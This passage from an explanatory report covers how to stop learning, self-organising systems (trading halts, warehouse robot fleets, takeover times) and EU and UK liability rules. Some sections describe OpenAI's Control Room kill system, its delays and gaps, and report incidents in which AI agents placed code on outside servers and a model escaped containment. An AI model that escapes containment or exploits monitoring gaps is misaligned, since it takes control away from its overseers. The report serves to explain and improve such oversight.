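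The futures exchange then paused trading in the contract automatically for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to rise.

Readers of the official report disagreed about its meaning. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* read it as tracing the crash to a single trade. In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010) read it as showing that "there was no one culprit". Chilton was a commissioner at the CFTC, the US futures regulator, which wrote the report with the SEC. The futures exchange's operator objected that more than half of the disputed selling took place while prices were already recovering. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

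A single seller may have started the fall, but its depth depended on how the other traders reacted. The owner of the selling algorithm could have given it a minimum price, which would have been enough if the algorithm was the whole problem. If the reactions also mattered, someone needs the power to stop all the traders at once, and the five-second pause is evidence that this can work.

### Halts, price bands and kill functions

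US exchanges now stop trading at two levels. Across the whole market, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, except near the end of the day. If the index falls 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day.

US regulators introduced price bands for individual shares in response to the Flash Crash. For most of the day, shares in large companies may trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, the exchange blocks any trade below $38 or above $42, so nobody can sell for a cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

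The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at every venue it uses. The firm's monitoring must also raise alerts within five seconds. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds. After an alert, a person may still have to decide to use the kill function, and each minute of hesitation would have cost Knight another $10 million. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought by mistake.

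Halts may also bring forward the selling they are meant to calm, because traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Each time, the market fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes of reopening, and the regulator suspended the rule after four days.

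The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, found that prices were 50 to 115 per cent more volatile on the first full day after a halt in a single share than after similar periods without a halt. By contrast, a working group of US exchanges examined the four market-wide halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

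China's two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, while the first two in the US were 6 apart. That may explain part of the difference, since traders who have just sat through one halt have more reason to rush if the next is close. Warehouse robots that learn could start rushing too. If the operator always closes an aisle when it holds ten robots, a robot that hurries in as the ninth avoids a detour, and the aisle fills faster.

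### Stopping a group that has no centre

An exchange can halt trading because every order on it passes through its computers. The warehouse robots choose their own routes, so a stop command has to reach each of them. If each robot has a 1 per cent chance of missing the message, the chance that all twenty stop is

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

Nearly one stop command in five would leave at least one robot moving. Sending the command three times would make it 99.998 per cent likely that every robot stops, if the misses are independent. But a robot behind a metal shelf may miss all three messages. The operator can ask for confirmation, though a robot that doesn't reply may have missed the command, or it may have stopped and its reply got lost.

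With 1,200 agents and the same 1 per cent, about 12 would keep working after a single command. They could still recruit newly started agents or pass on what the group had learned. Large AI models are also difficult to stop. Stan relays Bloomberg's point that they run in data centres around the world, which engineers build to keep working when one part fails, and that the model's owner may not control all of those centres.

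The alternative to a stop command is to make permission to move expire. Each robot may move only while it holds a valid permit, and the operator renews all permits by radio every second. To stop the fleet, the operator stops renewing them. A robot that loses radio contact also stops, whereas it would miss a stop command and keep moving.

The price is unnecessary stops. If each renewal has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting lost and the robots travel at 2 m/s, the designer faces this choice:

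| Missed renewals before a robot stops | Unnecessary stops in a fleet of 20 | Distance covered before braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One every 5 seconds | Up to 2 m |
| 2 | One every 8 minutes | Up to 4 m |
| 3 | One every 14 hours | Up to 6 m |
| 5 | One every 16 years | Up to 10 m |

Three or five looks best, but in practice losses happen together. If the transmitter fails for ten seconds, all twenty robots stop, whichever row the designer chose. Anyone can stop them deliberately by jamming the radio. The robots also must not be able to issue permits to themselves or to one another.

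OpenAI's research computers now work on a similar principle. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which researchers run models and can stop any of them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a monitor sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The process takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

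This design removes the need to reach each agent, because an agent that is refused output can't choose its next action. But a job keeps its permission if the monitor never sends the job's identity, and programs that an agent has already started elsewhere may keep running. In July, OpenAI's agents had their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and refusing the agents more output would not by itself have removed that code.

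### When "off" is dangerous

Whether it is safe to let a permit expire depends on the state the machine then enters. Standing still is usually safe for a warehouse robot but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and a drone that switches off falls. The control software of such machines needs a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating that keeps the machine safe until somebody can repair it or take over. The verified controller in a Simplex design provides one.

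Parts of a system that can each switch off safely may be dangerous if they all switch off at once, as an example from power grids shows. Older German rules made small solar installations disconnect when the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, a sign of too much power. As solar power spread, these installations came to supply far more than the 3 gigawatts that the continental European grid keeps ready to replace a sudden loss. If they had all disconnected at once, they could have caused a blackout. A 2012 regulation required more than 300,000 installations to be modified so that they would no longer switch off simultaneously.

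Fallback modes also depend on the system assessing the situation correctly. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi braked to a stop, but its software misjudged the collision. The taxi then pulled over to the side of the road, which is normally safe, and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres.

The warehouse operator might have four modes to choose from:

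| Mode | What the robots do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Keep working at a crawl | In a jam, which continues at lower speed |
| Finish and park | Deliver the bin they hold, then drive to a bay | With a faulty map, which sends them to the wrong place |
| Stand still | Brake and keep listening for commands | In front of the fire exit |
| Power off | Nothing | Whenever someone has to move them by radio |

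No mode suits every fault, so the operator should decide in advance which mode to use for each alarm. Otherwise, choosing a mode adds to the decision time.

A partial shutdown stops only the parts that seem dangerous. After the July attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more restricted way of running code and then examined the jobs one at a time. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

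To stop only part of a system, the operator has to know which parts are involved. Knight's staff did not know, and disabled the wrong code. In a self-organising fleet, the remaining parts also react. If the operator stops the five robots in aisle 3, the other fifteen reroute, and the jam may move to aisle 2. The operator therefore needs to check again a few minutes after a partial stop, even if it worked at first.

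### Handing control to a person

Some systems reach safety by handing control to a human. ISO/IEC recommend keeping this transfer within reasonable limits of time and complexity, and warn that both sides may be uncertain during the transfer. For instance, a robot may have stopped steering while the operator still believes it is avoiding obstacles by itself.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from automated cars. On average, drivers first acted about 2.7 seconds after the car's request. Many of those studies put drivers in an emergency with a few seconds' warning. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers could respond in their own time, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Those who had been reading generally took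 longer.

Touching the wheel is also easier than regaining awareness. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. At 30 metres a second, the average driver touches the controls after about 80 metres but may not steer steadily until the car has gone more than a kilometre. International rules for automated lane-keeping give the driver at least 10 seconds before the car starts stopping. Most drivers can respond in that time, but not all of them can regain steady control.

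A self-organising group has no single point of control for a person to take over. If an operator needs 10 seconds to understand each robot's position and task, twenty robots take more than three minutes, and the first will have moved on before the operator reaches the last. The fleet should therefore enter a fallback mode before it hands over control. Requests for help can also arrive at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis sent its remote assistants a surge of requests to confirm that the cars could cross. Some cars waited at the junctions for answers and added to the congestion.

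People lose skills they leave to automation, though not all at the same rate. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft was mostly intact, but they often had trouble keeping track of their position, choosing the next step and recognising failures. An operator would need those last three skills when a fleet has just failed in an unfamiliar way.

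This loss of skill can appear within months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. Warehouse staff could keep in practice by running the fleet by hand for an hour each month, though work would be slower during that hour.

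### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, announced in August 2026, sets a deadline for the decision, a step on which Knight had no guidance. Staff must now pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false, so they no longer need proof of a problem before they act.

An alert may come late. The company aims to issue it within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects the activity, because several automated reviewers examine a suspicion before a person does. The whole process, including Control Room's 35 seconds, can take about an hour. At the pace of the July attack, one action every 22 seconds, agents could take about 165 more actions in that time. A 30-minute delay may be acceptable for a slow search through files, but at the rate Knight Capital lost money, it would have cost $300 million.

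OpenAI wants to shorten the process by automating it. According to 凤凰网, its monitors can now either raise an alert or pause a job automatically, depending on the risk, and the company is trying to make stops, which now take 35 seconds, immediate. Immediate stops would shorten the hour by about 1 per cent. Letting the monitors pause jobs automatically could halve it, but every false alarm at the risk level that triggers a pause would then stop work before anyone had checked it.

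OpenAI's products also have a monitor that can stop a conversation by itself. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, it reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so an action may be complete before it is reviewed. *Misalignment monitoring* therefore advises developers to keep human approval for actions with serious consequences.

An automatic stop needs regular testing, as the failure of 20 September showed. OpenAI could test it by making a harmless job look dangerous and timing how long the job keeps running.

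OpenAI also had to decide when to start again. In July it had resumed its tests after a three-day pause, when the responsible leaders still did not know about the message board. After the September failure it paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that OpenAI would resume work only after confirming that its repairs worked and running more simulated attacks. It would not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and planned to start a new training run instead.

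## What the law asks of manufacturers and operators

If a system stops too late and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide which company is liable. The court can look for a mistake in the case of a conventional machine, such as a badly designed brake or a missed inspection, but it may find that nobody made a mistake if the machine learned its behaviour in use.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. On the traditional view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they understand and control it well enough. Matthias argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict how it will behave once it has learned from its surroundings, so blaming either seems unfair. He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a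 gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The main reply is that whoever releases or runs a machine they cannot predict is responsible for that choice. A company that cannot predict its machine usually knows this, and can still decide not to sell it or to sell it only with firm limits. Similarly, an owner who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible for doing so, even though they cannot foresee which child it will bite.

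This reply is a better argument for compensation than for blame. Suppose a manufacturer tests its robots thoroughly, limits their speed and sells a fleet that injures far fewer people than forklift trucks do. If a robot still injures someone, the company may have done nothing wrong, but making it pay can be fair because it profits from the robots and can spread the cost over all its customers. Lawyers call this strict liability, or liability without fault.

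EU legislators took the same view in the preamble to the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). They wrote that manufacturers who design products able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

### Safety rules for machines that keep learning

The EU also tries to prevent such harm through *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It lists the safety requirements a machine must meet before its manufacturer may sell it in the EU. On 20 January 2027 the regulation will replace an older directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an overview by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

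In the table below, the rule on settings applies to every machine. The other three rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can work with varying degrees of autonomy.

| Requirement | In the warehouse | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes no action beyond its defined task and movement space | A robot stays on the mapped floor | Does the map include the space in front of the fire exit? |
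| Neither the machine nor its users may change settings or rules, even during learning, if the change could create a hazard | A robot may learn new travel times, but not to pass closer to people | What if a change is harmless in one robot but sends all twenty into the same aisle? |
| The machine records data on its safety-related decisions and keeps them for a year | A robot logs why it braked | Who records how the robots influenced one another? |
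| Someone can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | The operator stops a robot, or the manufacturer updates it | Is stopping enough? |

The requirement that people can always correct the machine resembles ISO/IEC's condition that a system must accept instructions that change its state. Almost any robot meets the requirement if cutting the power counts as a correction. But the warehouse fleet may not meet it if a correction has to change what the robots have learned, because the operator can't change the learning rule and the manufacturer needs time to send an update.

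For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also requires a supervisory function where relevant. This function must let a person receive information from a distance and stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate while the function is inactive. Manufacturers must avoid designs that require people to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. A self-evolving machine must also give its operators an understandable explanation of what it is going to do and why. A warehouse robot could report its next turn this way, but it could not report a coming jam that was not part of any robot's plan.

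The regulation does not define "self-evolving", although the term's meaning affects who has to check a product. Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning need an assessment by an outside body, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. This rule clearly covers a vision module that keeps learning to recognise people while in use, but it may not cover one that its supplier trained and then froze before the sale. If current technology can't achieve the objective of any requirement, manufacturers only have to come as close to it as possible.

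### Liability after the sale

Under EU rules from 1985, a manufacturer can avoid paying for a defect by proving that it probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence would cover most faults that a machine learns in use. The EU's new liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), largely removes it. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even if it was not at fault.

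The central idea is "manufacturer's control", which lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates for a product, either itself or through another company. Control also extends to parts, connected services and modifications that the manufacturer supplies or agrees to. While a manufacturer has control, it can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose late if the cause was software, a connected service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety.

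Suppose a warehouse robot goes on sale in March 2027. By September it has learned to take corners so tightly that it hits a visitor in October. Because the manufacturer can still send updates, proving that the robot cornered safely in March does not help the manufacturer. If the manufacturer sent a repair in September that the warehouse failed to install, it would not be liable for a missing update, but a court might still hold it liable for what the robot's software had learned.

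A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product, as well as the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it. If learning changes a product so much that it counts as substantially modified, the law treats it as a new product, and a new ten-year period starts in which injured people can sue.

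A manufacturer still does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew. If a simulation of the whole fleet would have revealed a defect caused by emergent behaviour, the defence should fail, even though a test of one robot would not have revealed it. Member states may restrict this defence. Finland excludes it and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

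The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it must disclose. It must also presume a defect if the product violates a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example because it lacks a log that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

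The records that the Machinery Regulation requires may be of limited use in court. A machine has to keep them for one year, but an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The regulation also restricts the records to showing the authorities that the machine complies, so it is unclear whether a court could order a manufacturer to give them to an injured person.

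Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The warehouse company therefore can't use the directive to recover the cost of late orders. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI in July 2026, even if it had already applied. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible, including for harm during tests before release.

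An earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that a company developing or using AI was at fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, EU lawmakers were split over reviving such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

The new product liability rules cover products that first go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. A robot sold a week earlier stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2030. Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December. About four months before that deadline, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*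 to expect the new rules to cover apps and AI systems from the 9th. The Austrian government had still not sent parliament a bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but the country's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

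### Oversight and monitoring under the AI Act

The liability directive places most of the burden on manufacturers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also gives duties to operators, which it calls "deployers". It uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including safety components used in managing road traffic.

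A learning traffic-light controller may be a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition in July 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. According to the preamble, software meant only to optimise performance has no safety purpose, so a controller meant only to shorten queues counts only if its failure or malfunction is dangerous. The definition fits badly if the controller creates a dangerous queue while working as designed, because nothing has malfunctioned.

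The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can notice unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it in a safe state. EU trading rules similarly require a kill function. If the system keeps learning, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as happened with the hospital software that learned from records listing its own missed patients as healthy. The provider can describe future changes from learning in the original assessment so that they do not require a new one, as with the FDA's change control plans.

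The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Under this duty, the warehouse company that can see the floor would have to inform the one that can change the software.

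After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. This post-market monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". Few duties in EU law come closer to addressing self-organisation, but the Act leaves much to the provider's judgement. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template.

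The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Product liability directive | Products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
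| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is not clear whether a system's continued learning counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a city's traffic lights, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

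The Omnibus removed machines from the AI Act's main high-risk rules and obliged the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, this was a late amendment that long remained contentious. EUROGIP expects the effect to depend on the Commission's exact wording.

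The Commission must carry over the article on providers' post-market monitoring but need not carry over the article on deployers. A warehouse operator may therefore never have a duty under these rules to monitor its robots and report risks to their manufacturer.

### How Britain divides the duties

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for self-driving vehicles before anything goes wrong. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically its developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If a vehicle can travel without a person ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. One company may hold both roles. If a vehicle has a person in charge, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives itself, but must take over when the vehicle signals them to.

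This narrows Matthias's gap, because a known company has accepted responsibility in advance and had to show that it has the money and competence to bear it. Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 Act. The vehicle's insurer pays injured people first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Neither role covers the traffic as a whole. If cars from two developers block a junction because each is waiting for the other, each developer answers only for its own cars. However, the Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and report on this every year. A similar duty for warehouses would require someone to monitor all the robots on a floor together. The British government has said it plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

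### Two robots in front of one exit

Suppose a warehouse company buys one robot from manufacturer A and one from manufacturer B in spring 2027. The passage to an emergency exit is 2.4 metres wide, and each robot is 0.9 metres wide. Under both specifications, a robot may wait in a passage if at least 1.2 metres remain free. Each robot calculates the free space from its map and its own width. One robot waiting alone leaves 1.5 metres. One day both wait there side by side, as their specifications allow, and leave only 0.6 metres. A fire breaks out, and a worker who can't get past in time suffers burns.

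The warehouse company has the clearest duty. A 1989 EU directive on workplaces requires employers to keep emergency exits clear at all times. The company can't excuse itself by showing that the robots worked as designed. National law determines whether the worker can sue the company or must claim from an accident insurance scheme.

The warehouse company may also count as a manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, several machines form a single machine if they serve the same purpose and someone has "arranged and controlled" them to "function as an integral whole". A company that assembles such a machine for its own use must assess its risks, including those from interactions between the parts. This could apply if one order system directs both robots, but probably does not if they have separate tasks and only share the floor.

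A self-organising fleet falls between these cases. The criteria in the Commission's guide to the older machinery directive were a common function, units that affect one another's operation and a common control system. The robots in such a fleet share a function and affect one another, but their designers deliberately left out central control. On a strict reading, the lack of central control means that nobody has to assess the fleet as a whole.

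Manufacturers A and B must each assess their own robot under conditions they can reasonably foresee. These include a warehouse with robots of several brands, so an authority could argue that the robots should have measured the free space instead of calculating it. But the regulation's explicit duty to assess interactions applies only to machines that form an integral whole.

The worker can sue both manufacturers under the liability directive, because courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products. If both robots are defective and the damages are 90,000 euros, the worker can demand the full sum from A, which can then try to recover a share from B. If only A's robot is defective, A still owes the full sum, even though the warehouse company failed to keep the exit clear.

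The claim fails if the court decides that each robot was as safe as people could expect. The directive covers defective products, and a pattern that arises between two products is not a product. The worker therefore has to find a defect in at least one robot, unless the fleet counts as a single machine. The presumptions help when a defect is hard to prove, but the worker must still show that one is likely.

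The answer could change if the robots exchange messages. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it has agreed to connect to its product, and any item "inter-connected with" the product counts as a component. Read literally, this definition could make B's robot a component of A's. A court might reject that reading for two complete machines. In any case, according to the preamble, a manufacturer does not agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands.

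The AI requirements for machinery will probably not settle the case either. Even if they applied in 2027, they would cover only high-risk systems, and software that picks waiting places to save time may not count as high-risk. If it did, A and B would have to monitor interactions with other AI systems, but each receives data only from its own robots, while the warehouse company can see both sets of robots.

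Contracts could make up for some of this. Reed Smith advises companies to agree on who is responsible for safety-related updates and who must supply the information needed to defend a claim. The warehouse company could also require both manufacturers to mark the passage as a no-stopping zone and to share their robots' positions. A contract can divide the costs among the three companies, but it can't reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the worker.
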